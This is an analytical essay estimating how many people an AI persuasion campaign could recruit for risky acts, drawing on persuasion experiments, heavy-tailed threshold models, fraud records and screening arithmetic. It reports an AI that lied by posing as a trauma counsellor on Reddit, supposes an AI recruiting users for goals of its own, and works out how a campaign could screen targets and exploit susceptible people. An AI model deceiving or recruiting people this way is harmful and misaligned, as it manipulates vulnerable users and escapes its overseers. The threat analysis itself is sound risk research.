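The figures on AI conversations fit this argument. In the comparison with human experts, AI shifted opinions less than three times as much as randomly chosen online workers did, whereas uptake in the table above runs from 0.4% to 97%. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the choice of strategy made little difference to the number of signatures in their petition experiments, and suggested that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all. The argument applies less well to an insider plot, where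 the campaign can't make up for a weak pitch by approaching more people.

Tadepalli's evidence that AI persuasion has failed in practice is mixed. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversations. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply to a chatbot and it shifts their support by 10 points, average support among everyone targeted rises by 0.17 points, which is too small to detect given a four-point polling error. Nor could anyone tell from an election result whether a campaign had recruited 50 people.

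Foreign influence operations are better evidence. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five of them, and according to Tadepalli none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can only report on the operations it catches.

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, including getting attention and building relationships. But Linch also describes a success outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and it outperformed about 98% of human users. The AI lied freely, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor.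 Everyone it answered had asked for arguments, so it did not have to work to get their attention.

The main reply to the sceptics is that a great many people already talk to AI by choice. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the main chatbots in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, including to talk about politics. Users of companion apps treat the AI as a friend or partner. In these settings the user starts the conversation and may come back the next day, so an AI trying to recruit them would not be limited by the low reply rates of cold messages.

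In the earlier example of a risky task, where 2% of people replied, the campaign needed 100,000 contacts per recruit. If everyone is already in a conversation and the other rates stay the same, it needs 2,000. But the other rates might change. Someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet hasn't shown the curiosity of someone who answers a stranger's text, and may be alarmed if the assistant brings up an errand. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

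This route is open only to the company that runs the assistant, anyone who secretly gains control of it, and the AI itself if it pursues goals of its own. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about malicious actors taking over systems that people rely on for political advice. Everyone else has to message strangers or attract users to their own chatbot, and still faces the low reply rates and the risk that platforms block their accounts.

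## Why does an average effect say little about rare recruits?

The number of people an AI recruits depends on how many of the people it talks to do what it asks. If the task is dangerous, only the most willing few will agree, and the average effect across all participants in an experiment reveals little about them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a conversation raises agreement with a statement by an average of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is realistic, since Bocconi University describes an experiment with nearly 26,000 Americans in which one AI-written message of about 200 words moved opinions by an average of 5.77 points. The average would be 5 points whether every participant moved 5 points or one in twenty went from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move. A recruiter would much prefer the second case, because one convert may be useful, while twenty slightly more sympathetic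 people probably aren't.

Researchers can't check which of these happened by looking at individuals. The effect on one person is the difference between what that person does after the conversation and what they would have done without it, and researchers can observe only one of the two. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A control group shows what the persuaded group would have done on average without the conversation, but not what any one member would have done.

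Many opinion experiments question the same people before and after the conversation, but the change in one person's answers doesn't reliably show how much the conversation changed their opinion. People don't always give the same answer twice, so someone who goes from 60 to 70 might have answered 66 the second time without the conversation.

Comparing all the answers in the two groups also doesn't show whether a few people changed their minds completely or many people moved slightly. Suppose 5% of the control group answer 0 and the other 95% are spread evenly over the scale from 0 to 100, while in the persuaded group 5% answer 100 and the other 95% are spread evenly. The averages are 47.5 and 52.5. The conversation may have turned 5% of people from complete opponents into complete supporters. But the results would be the same if 90% of people had moved up by 5.3 points and the rest by less.

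The answers can sometimes rule out a uniform effect. If a conversation moved everyone by the same amount, the answers would be just as spread out afterwards as in the control group, so a difference in spread means that people responded differently. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) includes a test based on this idea. However, equal spread doesn't show that everyone responded the same way. In the example above, the spread is identical in both groups, so the test would detect nothing even if one person in twenty had been converted.

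### How many people did the conversation move to act?

We can say more about an act that people either do or don't do. Suppose 5% of the control group act, compared with 15% of those who had the persuasive conversation. People fall into four types, depending on whether they would act after the conversation and whether they would act without it. The table shows the two most extreme mixtures of these types that fit the results.

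| Type of person | Acts without persuasion | Acts after persuasion | Share if nobody is put off | Share if as many as possible are put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing either way | Yes | Yes | 5% | 0% |
| Moved to act | No | Yes | 10% | 15% |
| Put off | Yes | No | 0% | 5% |
| Unwilling either way | No | No | 85% | 80% |

To derive the limits, let a be the share of people who are willing either way. The 15% who act after persuasion consist of these people and those whom the conversation moved to act. The 5% who act without persuasion consist of the same willing people and those whom the conversation would put off. So

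share moved to act = 15% − a

share put off = 5% − a

Neither share can be negative, so a lies between 0% and 5%, and the conversation moved between 10% and 15% of people to act. If p₀ is the rate in the control group and p₁ the rate after persuasion, the general rule is

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share moved to act ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that these limits are the tightest possible without further data or assumptions. They also give limits on what share of the people who acted after the conversation did so because of it. In this example, that share is between two thirds and all of them.

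Economists often measure persuasion only among people who would not have acted without it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of these people who act after persuasion. Here they make up 95% of the population, so the persuasion rate is between 10.5% (10/95) and 15.8% (15/95).

If the conversation puts nobody off, the lower figures are exact. In *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), Jun and Lee consider this assumption plausible for persuasive messages, but warn that forceful or manipulative ones can provoke resistance. Without it, the limits can be very wide. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, 34% would sign a petition after reading cards and 40% after talking to the AI. Using the AI instead of the cards could have persuaded 6% of people and put off nobody, or persuaded 40% and put off 34%.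 The second is far-fetched, but the percentages don't exclude it.

Breaking the results down by group can narrow the range, as Kallus does in *What's the Harm?* (2022) for treatments that harm some people. Suppose half of the participants in the 5% and 15% example distrust AI, and 10% of them act in the control group but none do after the conversation. The conversation has then dissuaded that entire 10%. To match the overall figures, nobody in the other half can act without the conversation, and 30% must act after it. The conversation must therefore have moved exactly 15% of all participants to act, which is the top of the range.

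For rare acts, this uncertainty almost disappears, because the gap between the two limits can't be larger than the rate in the control group. If 1 person in 10,000 would hand over a password without persuasion and 5 in 10,000 do so after it, the AI must have persuaded between 4 and 5 in 10,000. Rare recruits are hard to predict mainly because nobody has measured the rates for such acts, not because of backlash. A forecaster has to extrapolate from common acts.

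### A threshold model

A simple model shows how badly that extrapolation can go. Every person has a willingness W, and every act has a cost c on the same scale. A person who is asked to act does so if W is greater than c. Persuasion adds an amount d to everyone's willingness, so

compliance rate without persuasion = share of people with W > c

compliance rate with persuasion = share of people with W > c − d

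The scale's unit is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Average willingness is 0 and d is 0.2 SD, a small shift that would move someone in the middle of a normal curve past another 8% of the population.

Everyone gets the same push, but only the few people who were less than 0.2 SD short of the threshold for acting change what they do. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) makes the general point that how much an effect varies between people depends on the scale chosen for the outcome.

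The results also depend on how willingness is distributed. The obvious assumption is a normal (bell-shaped) curve, under which about 16% of people are more than 1 SD above the average, 2.3% are more than 2 SD above, and only 3 in 100,000 are more than 4 SD above.

The alternative is a distribution with a heavy tail, in which extreme cases are far more common than a normal curve with the same spread would allow. A standard example is Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy its tails are). Dividing its values by √3 gives it a standard deviation of 1, the same as the normal curve. The share of people above a cost c is then

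1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan(c) + c/(1 + c²)]

with the arctangent in radians. The table gives the number of people per 100,000 who would act under each assumption.

| Cost of the act | Normal: no persuasion | Normal: with persuasion | Heavy-tailed: no persuasion | Heavy-tailed: with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 15,866 | 21,186 | 9,085 | 12,995 |
| 2 SD | 2,275 | 3,593 | 2,026 | 2,628 |
| 3 SD | 135 | 256 | 692 | 837 |
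| 4 SD | 3 | 7 | 308 | 357 |

For the easy act, with a threshold of 1 SD, persuasion raises compliance by 5.3 percentage points under the normal curve and 3.9 under the heavy-tailed one. These results alone give no reason to expect a large difference between the two populations for other acts. The heavy-tailed population even looks less promising to a recruiter, because it has fewer moderately willing people.

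For the hard act, which has a threshold of 4 SD, the heavy-tailed population has about a hundred times as many willing people as the normal one before any persuasion. Persuasion more than doubles the number of willing people in the normal population but raises it by only about 16% in the heavy-tailed one.

An average effect is a poor guide to rare recruits because the number gained depends on how quickly the curve falls. Far out on a normal curve, the fall is so steep that more people are just below the threshold, the willingness an act requires, than above it, and a small push brings many of them over. A heavy tail falls slowly, so few people are just below the threshold compared with those already above it. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) ranks distributions by their tail index, a standard measure of how steeply such a tail falls, with lower values meaning heavier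 tails. Here the index is 3, so doubling a high threshold cuts the number of willing people to roughly an eighth (2³ = 8). Raising it from 4 SD to 8 SD leaves 41 willing people per 100,000, compared with less than one in a quadrillion under the normal curve.

In the heavy-tailed case, a small push raises the number of people willing to do a hard act by a proportion roughly equal to the tail index times the push, divided by the act's difficulty. With a tail index of 3, a push of 0.2 SD and a difficulty of 4 SD, that gives 3 × 0.2/4 = 15%, close to the exact figure. This proportional gain shrinks as the act gets harder, whereas under the normal curve it grows.

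### Finding people or persuading them

These differences affect where a campaign should spend its effort. Suppose it has a conversation with each of a million people and asks them all to do the hard act.

| Strength of persuasion | Recruits, normal | Recruits, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request | 32 | 3,083 |
| 0.2 SD | 72 | 3,568 |
| 0.4 SD | 159 | 4,159 |

If the tails are thin, as in a normal curve, persuasion multiplies the tiny number of people who would have agreed to a plain request. More than half of the 72 recruits would have refused one, and an AI with twice the persuasive effect would recruit more than twice as many people. The AI's persuasiveness therefore matters a great deal to the campaign.

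With heavy tails, about one person in 324 would already agree to a plain request, so 86% of the recruits in the 0.2 SD row would have agreed without persuasion. Doubling the effect to 0.4 SD would bring in only 17% more recruits. Talking to a group in which willing people are twice as common would roughly double the number of recruits, so the campaign would gain more from finding willing people than from improving its arguments.

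In the heavy-tailed case, a persuasive effect of 0.2 SD adds 485 recruits, compared with about 40 under the normal curve. But the size of the effect is the wrong measure of the danger here, because the campaign would be nearly as dangerous if the AI couldn't persuade anyone and simply asked a million people.

### Why an experiment on an easy act cannot settle the question

Researchers can't tell from the easy act's results which curve is right, even though the table gives 16% and 21% under one curve and 9% and 13% under the other. Nobody knows in advance how demanding the act is on this scale or how strong the push is. A forecaster has to estimate both from the results, and with two unknowns and two percentages, either curve can be made to fit.

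Suppose 15.9% of a control group sign a petition and 21.2% sign after persuasion. The normal curve fits both percentages exactly if the threshold for signing is 1 SD above average willingness and persuasion raises willingness by 0.2 SD. The heavy-tailed curve also fits exactly, with a threshold of 0.69 SD and an increase of 0.16 SD. A larger experiment would measure the two percentages more precisely, but both curves would still fit. But for an act with a threshold of 4 SD, the normal curve gives 7 recruits per 100,000 people after persuasion, while the heavy-tailed curve gives about 350.

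Measuring a second, harder act would help show which curve is right. If 2.3% of people do it without persuasion and 3.6% with it, as the normal curve implies for a threshold 2 SD above the mean, the heavy-tailed curve fits those figures only if the push is 0.33 SD, about twice the push that fit the petition. If the AI pushes equally hard in both cases, the heavy-tailed curve must be wrong. But an AI may well be better at arguing for one act than for another, and then the comparison doesn't show which curve is right. Asking the same people repeatedly can provide more evidence.

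Toxicologists have the same problem when they use the effects of high doses in animals to estimate what a tiny dose does to the most sensitive people. One of their methods assumes that each person becomes ill above some threshold dose, and that these thresholds follow a log-normal curve (their logarithms follow a normal curve). *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam, 2009) compared one such curve with another standard shape, the gamma distribution. The two agreed closely over most of the observable range, but at the dose where the log-normal curve gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, the gamma curve gave 1 in 100.

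They then fitted three types of curve to 198 real data sets on how people's bodies take up and process chemicals. The log-normal curve fitted best in only 38 of them, and in most cases the three differed very little. A good fit in the middle of the data was therefore no reason to trust any of the curves in the tail.

Adding up many small independent influences tends to produce a normal curve, and a person's willingness to break the law might be such a sum, of temperament, money worries, loyalty and so on. But the approximation is worst in the tails. Crump and colleagues considered a case with ten influences that multiply, so that their logarithms add up. Where the true risk was 1 in 100,000, the log-normal approximation gave 1 in 100 million. In other cases it overestimated the risk. One large influence, such as a desperate debt or a grudge against an employer, might also matter more than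 all the small ones together.

Even with the right type of curve, the data may not determine which version of it to use. The National Academy of Sciences' *Problems of Risk Estimation* gives an example in which researchers fed the disinfectant hexachlorophene to groups of 20 rats. At the highest dose, 10 rats in one generation and 3 in the next had brain lesions, and at the lower doses none did. The Academy used a single type of curve to extrapolate to the much lower dose that its usual safety factors would allow for people. The best estimate of the risk at that dose was about 3 in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 in 100 million to 9.5%.

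A direct test would distinguish the two curves much more easily. If researchers asked 8,000 people to do the hard act, half of them after persuasion, they would expect no recruits, or perhaps one, under the normal curve and about 27 under the heavy-tailed curve. But researchers can't ethically ask people to commit a real crime, and asking them to do something harmless wouldn't test the same thing.

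### Weak points of the model

These calculations don't show that willingness has heavy tails. The 3 degrees of freedom are arbitrary, and with 30 the curve would be much closer to normal. The tail needn't be smooth either. Suppose 3 people in 1,000 would do anything a stranger asked, and everyone else follows the normal curve. An experiment on the easy act would give practically the same result as before, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. For the hard act, 303 people per 100,000 would be willing without persuasion and 307 with it.

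A more serious problem is that the model puts all acts on one scale. It assumes that anyone willing to carry a suspicious parcel would also sign a petition, because signing is less demanding. But someone in debt may carry the parcel for money and have no interest in petitions, while a committed activist may sign every petition and be appalled by the parcel. If willingness to do one act is only loosely related to willingness to do another, petition results are even less informative about crimes than the model implies. Crump and colleagues criticise the toxicological method on similar grounds, showing that combining several factors into a single threshold is generally invalid because the factors can interact in ways the calculation leaves out.

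The model also treats the willingness an act requires as fixed, but a deceptive campaign can hide how much the act requires. If a lie makes an act that requires willingness 4 SD above average seem to require only 1 SD above average, the number of people who would agree under the normal curve rises from 3 to nearly 16,000 per 100,000. No realistic improvement in arguments for the undisguised act would have a comparable effect.

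The assumption that everyone gets the same push matters just as much. Suppose the AI adds 2 SD to the willingness of a random 10% of people and has no effect on the rest. The average push is still 0.2 SD. Under the normal curve, compliance with the easy act rises by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 5.3 if everyone gets the same push. That difference would be hard to notice given how much results vary between real experiments. But compliance with the hard act rises from 3 to 230 per 100,000, rather than to 7.

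In that case, nearly all the recruits would be people the AI had persuaded, even though willingness has thin tails. So the advice to look for people who are already willing, instead of persuading others, holds only if the AI affects people fairly equally. If a few people are far more open to its influence than the rest, a campaign would do best to find those people and then persuade them.

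## How unevenly is susceptibility spread?

Susceptibility is one person's probability of complying with a given request from a given persuader. Experiments that compare groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly find that the groups respond to arguments similarly. Records of people's behavior suggest that individuals differ far more. In one large set of fraud records, fewer than one victim in ten supplied 62% of the money.

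### Different groups respond alike

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, uses a series of randomised experiments to argue that nearly everyone who hears a persuasive argument moves a little towards it, including people who dislike it. Arguments that backfire are "rare to nonexistent". The opinions of opposed groups stay far apart but shift by about the same amount, typically around 5 percentage points.

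In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, and the rest read nothing. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats in a sample of online workers, and by 0.52 and 0.29 in a sample of policy professionals. Coppock calls these differences mild, although Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. A factor of two is small for an estimate of recruits. In the threshold model, two populations that looked similar on an easy act differed a hundredfold on a hard one.

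Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments, but not messages about which side supports what. Those messages can push groups in opposite directions. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill, for example, usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. A recruiter who appeals to loyalty instead of evidence should therefore get more uneven results.

The experiments that compared AI with expert humans also found few differences between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues split their participants into 49 subgroups by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI had a statistically significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 pp over the human persuaders in 45 of them. Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly affected the lead, which was larger among people who agreed less at the start and among those who knew less about the issue. This is indirect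 evidence about susceptibility, because a group that was unusually open to both AI and human persuaders could show an ordinary lead.

### Personalised arguments add little

Tailoring a message to its reader helps only if different arguments work best on different people.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages to Americans on four political issues. It tailored some messages to as many as nine of the reader's characteristics, others to the wrong characteristics, and wrote the rest for a general audience. The general messages moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance overall, but the tailored messages did significantly worse on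 two of the four issues. Giving GPT-4 more characteristics made no clear difference.

The researchers suggest several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also represent the beliefs of small groups inaccurately, or it may stereotype each group in a way that its members find off-putting.

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI better information about each participant, including their initial opinion and their written reasons for it. They also trained some models on personal data and tried a scoring system that picked the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, about a twentieth of the overall effect, and no method added more than 1 percentage point.

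Other studies give mixed evidence on whether tailoring works. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that testing one model with one prompting method cannot show that personalisation does not make AI more persuasive.

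Some people could be far more susceptible than others even if tailoring messages to individuals never worked. Suppose that 1% of people do whatever a chatbot suggests and the other 99% never do. Tailoring would achieve nothing, because the 1% would comply without it and the rest would refuse regardless. The personalisation results suggest that a campaign has little to gain from knowing each target's tastes, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a susceptible minority exists.

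### Opponents change their minds, supporters act

People's existing views on the issue seem to matter more than their age or party. In the *Science* experiments, people who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved by an average of 15.2 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for all participants. The most persuasive set-up moved these opponents by an estimated 26.5 pp. Opponents have more room to move on the scale, which may partly explain why they moved more than participants overall.

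The pattern reverses for actions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 out of 7 before the conversation. The AI changed behaviour mainly among supporters, but it changed opinions mainly among the other participants. A further check indicated that this was not because supporters had too little room left on the scale to show a change in opinion. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuading people and mobilising those who agree.

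If the pattern holds, the effect measured in one population can be very different from the effect in another. To take an extreme case, suppose half the participants in the second petition experiment were supporters and accounted for the whole 19.7 pp rise in signatures. The conversation would have raised signing by 39.4 pp among supporters and not at all among everyone else. If the same AI talked to a population in which only 5% supported the cause, it would raise signing by about 2 pp, a tenth of the published effect. A campaign for something most people find strange or alarming would start with far fewer sympathisers than a petition against child poverty.

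The cause also affected how much effort people put in. In the first petition experiment, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

People can switch from opposing a policy to supporting it after only a small shift in opinion. In the experiments with expert humans, 48% of initial opponents supported the policy after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But someone who starts at 40 out of 100 needs to move just over 10 points to become a supporter, and opponents in the *Science* experiments moved by 15 on average. Some people would also have switched after a neutral chat. The 48% therefore doesn't show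 that a few people changed completely. Someone who has gone from 40 to 55 is a lukewarm supporter, and the petition results suggest that people need more than lukewarm support to act.

### Some fraud victims pay again and again

Fraud provides evidence about what people do outside experiments. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) describes databases that US postal inspectors seized from four scams, which operated between 1999 and 2018. Two ran fake lotteries and sweepstakes, and two sold psychic readings. The databases recorded 11.9 million payments from 1,383,755 people.

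*Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8.8% of the victims paid more than 20 times. The second row of this table follows from the totals.

| Number of payments | Share of victims | Average total loss | Share of the scammers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 | 8.8% | $1,771 | 62% |
| 20 or fewer | 91.2% | About $104 | 38% |

The victims who lost the most did so mainly because they paid more often. Sweepstakes victims sent around $23 each time, however often they had paid before. Victims of the psychic scams sent about $20 the first time and about $32 each time after that.

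Luck cannot explain a concentration this strong. The average victim paid about 8.6 times. If all victims had been equally likely to pay at any given time, about 330 of them (1 in 4,000) would have paid more than 20 times, but about 122,000 did. Equal chances would also have left less than 0.2% of victims paying only once, compared with the actual 38%.

Age explains little of this. People in their 70s and 80s were only 9% more likely to be defrauded again than people in their 50s, and those under 30 were 24% less likely. Age mattered more for the total lost, since people in their 80s accounted for less than 15% of victims but nearly 30% of losses. Personality may not explain much either. Koning, Junger and Veldkamp analysed a Dutch fraud survey that had detailed background information on each person, and found no clear personality profile that set victims apart.

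Large differences in how often people paid do not prove equally large differences in susceptibility. The databases include only people who paid at least once and don't show how many letters each person received. Scammers may well have written more often to people who had already paid, and some victims were probably on the mailing lists for longer than others.

Being defrauded may also make a person easier to defraud. Snyder and Golladay's *It Happened Again* found some support for this in survey data, and less for the alternative that some people are at higher risk all along. In the mail scams, the second payment came 201 days after the first on average, while people who had paid more than 20 times were paying again about every 20 days. Either explanation could account for the shorter gaps, but so could more frequent letters. Which explanation is right matters for recruitment, because if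 complying makes people more compliant, a campaign can create its most reliable helpers instead of having to find them.

A $23 payment is a small act, so these records are best as evidence about recruits who do small things repeatedly. Other frauds show that strangers can also persuade people to give up large sums. According to FBI figures reported by HousingWire, Americans aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints about internet crime in 2025, and more than 12,400 of them, about 6%, had lost over $100,000 each. The size of a loss depends on how much money a person has as well as how easily they are persuaded. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, and its victims expected to make money. They resemble people tricked into helping a campaign, so their losses are weak evidence of how many people would knowingly do something dangerous.

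### Rare users of chatbots

AI companies can observe people who are too rare to study in ordinary experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of serious distress or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. The last column shows how many such people an experiment would include if it drew 1,000 of those users at random.

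| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Expected among 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.7 |
| Emotional dependence | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 |

OpenAI cautions that the estimates are rough and that the categories overlap, so the rows should not be added. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, quotes the company as saying that the conversations "indicate possible signs" of an emergency, which falls short of a diagnosis.

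These figures show how common the signs are, but not whether ChatGPT caused them. Showing that would require a comparison with similar people who don't use it, because any group of 800 million people includes many who have psychosis or mania for other reasons. The figures also don't show that an AI could recruit these people. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to follow a plan, and someone who is very attached to a chatbot may still refuse to break the law for it.

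They do show how a trait can be common enough to matter to a campaign and still go undetected in an experiment. Suppose everyone in the 0.07% went from complete disagreement to complete agreement after one conversation, and nobody else moved. The average would rise by 0.07 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured the AI's lead over online workers, the margin of error was ±1.5 points, about twenty times as large.

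### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

Groups can have similar averages even if the people within them differ enormously. Suppose a conversation is certain to get 3% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans to act, and has no effect on anyone else. The party averages differ by only 2 percentage points, even though each party contains both people who are certain to act and people who can't be persuaded at all. If the parties are the same size, party membership accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in susceptibility between individuals. A researcher who compared the parties would correctly report similar effects but miss nearly all of that variation.

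Research on social media has the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of how teenagers' well-being varied with their use of social media. Some teenagers felt better when they used it more, some felt worse, and the rest showed little or no difference. The study did not establish cause and effect, and Li and colleagues warn that searching for affected subgroups can produce unreliable findings.

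Opinion scales are especially bad at revealing people who would go to extremes. On a scale that ends at 100, someone who strongly agrees with a cause gets the same score as someone who would go to prison for it. If a conversation made the first person willing to go to prison too, their score would not change. So even if everyone's opinions shifted equally, that would be weak evidence that people are equally easy to recruit for a serious crime.

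Researchers could test whether some people are generally easier to convince by trying to persuade the same people on several subjects. If the same people changed their opinions most each time, that would suggest a general susceptibility; otherwise, the topic or chance would be a better explanation. The three opinion experiments with expert humans already provide suitable data, since they include 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, about four each. These data could not show whether the people who are easier to convince would take a serious risk for the AI.

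## What does screening for willing people change?

If only a few people would do a dangerous task, a campaign could save effort by screening, which means using easily collected early signals to decide whom to pursue. The value of screening depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population who would do the task. When the base rate is very low, even a good test mostly picks out people who would not do it.

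### A good test for a rare trait

Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are willing to do some task, a base rate of 0.01%. A test catches 90% of the willing and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags

100 × 90% = 90 willing people

999,900 × 1% = 9,999 others

Only 90 of the 10,089 people flagged, or 0.9%, are willing. The test wrongly flags just 1% of unwilling people, but they outnumber the willing by about 10,000 to one, so that 1% comes to 9,999 people.

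The test still helps a campaign that can hold only 10,000 conversations. Such a campaign would meet about 89 willing people on average if it chose from those flagged, compared with one if it chose at random. But a campaign that can talk to all million people doesn't need the test, and would miss 10 of the 100 willing people if it talked only to those flagged.

Screening reduces the number of conversations a campaign needs, but it doesn't increase the number of willing people. The 0.9% success rate applies only to the 10,089 people the test flagged. A forecaster who applies that rate to a million conversations gets about 9,000 recruits from a population that contains only 100 willing people.

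A second test can help greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, meaning that a person who wrongly passed the first test is no more likely than anyone else to wrongly pass the second. The table shows who remains after each kind of screening.

| Screening | Willing people left | Others left | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One test | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
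| Two tests, independent mistakes | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two tests, a tenth of false alarms shared | 81 | 1,090 | 7% |
| Two tests, identical mistakes | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the fourth row, the second test is certain to wrongly flag a tenth of the people the first test wrongly flagged, and has the usual 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the rest. This overlap cuts the share of willing people from 45% to 7%, and if the two tests made identical mistakes, the second would add nothing.

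An AI model that reads the same text twice is likely to repeat its mistakes. If a novelist asks a chatbot about smuggling, the model may wrongly identify the novelist as a promising smuggler both times.

### A campaign with no screening

Past spam campaigns show how rarely people act when contacted indiscriminately. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They changed the links in some of the messages to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, and recorded what visitors did there.

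Over 26 days, the researchers tracked almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Excluding automated programs, the site had about 10,500 visitors, and 28 of them tried to buy something. That is one visitor per 33,000 messages, and one attempted purchase per 375 visitors, or per 12.4 million messages. These rates are low partly because spam filters and dead addresses kept many of the messages from reaching an inbox.

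About 122 million other messages invited people to run a program, mostly by posing as an electronic postcard. People ran it on 541 computers. That rate was about 55 times the rate of orders in the pharmacy campaign, where the average order was nearly $100. The program appeared to be free, although the spammers' version would have taken over the computer.

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, while a commercial spammer would have charged more than $25,000 to send the messages. Such a campaign makes sense only for someone who can send email almost for free, as Storm's operators could.

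At the pharmacy's rate, a million messages would produce 0.08 recruits. Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against applying their rates to other settings, and an AI that can answer questions has obvious advantages over an advertisement for pills. Still, the study shows that an unscreened campaign can succeed thousands of times less often than experiments with paid volunteers would suggest.

It also shows how people can screen themselves. Visitors to the pharmacy site were about 33,000 times as likely to try to buy something as people on the mailing list, because nobody could buy without clicking first. This screening didn't require the spammers to know anything about their customers.

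### When wasted conversations are worth the cost

Fraudsters who talk to their victims have to worry about the people who take up their time and never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a classification problem. Let N be the number of people in the population, d the share who would pay if approached, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of approaching someone who won't pay. A fraudster who approaches a share t of the payers and a share f of everyone else can expect

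profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

The gains from true targets therefore have to exceed the costs of false ones. If the fraudster approaches everyone, t and f are both 1, and this condition becomes

d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If only 100 people in a million would pay, that multiple rises to 9,999. Screening with the test described above lowers it to 111, and adding a second, independent test lowers it to 1.2.

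Many tests produce a score, so the fraudster also has to choose a cut-off. A high cut-off wastes little effort but misses most of the payers. As the fraudster lowers it, both t and f rise, and profit peaks where

rise in t / rise in f = (1 − d)/d × C/G

Beyond that point, talking to more people costs more than it brings in. The right-hand side gets smaller as C falls, so cheaper conversations justify a lower cut-off.

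The next table applies this rule to the same million people, assuming each recruit is worth $1,000 to the campaign. The test is the weakest of three that Herley considers. It gives a randomly chosen willing person a higher score than a randomly chosen unwilling person 90% of the time.

| Cost of a wasted conversation | Willing people approached | Others approached |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2 | 64 |
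| $1 | 36 | 14,800 |
| 5 cents | 90 | 300,000 |

If each failed attempt costs $20, the most profitable plan is to approach 66 people and find two of the willing. If each costs five cents, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to run their chatbot for one conversation, the most profitable plan is to approach 300,000 people and find 90. The test is equally good in both cases, so cheap conversations let a campaign succeed with a test that would be nearly useless to a human fraudster.

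Cheap attempts also make a long run of failures affordable. Herley points out that a fraudster who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 1,000. The fraudster then can't tell whether to keep going or give up, having spent $20,000 if each attempt costs $20, but only $50 if each costs five cents.

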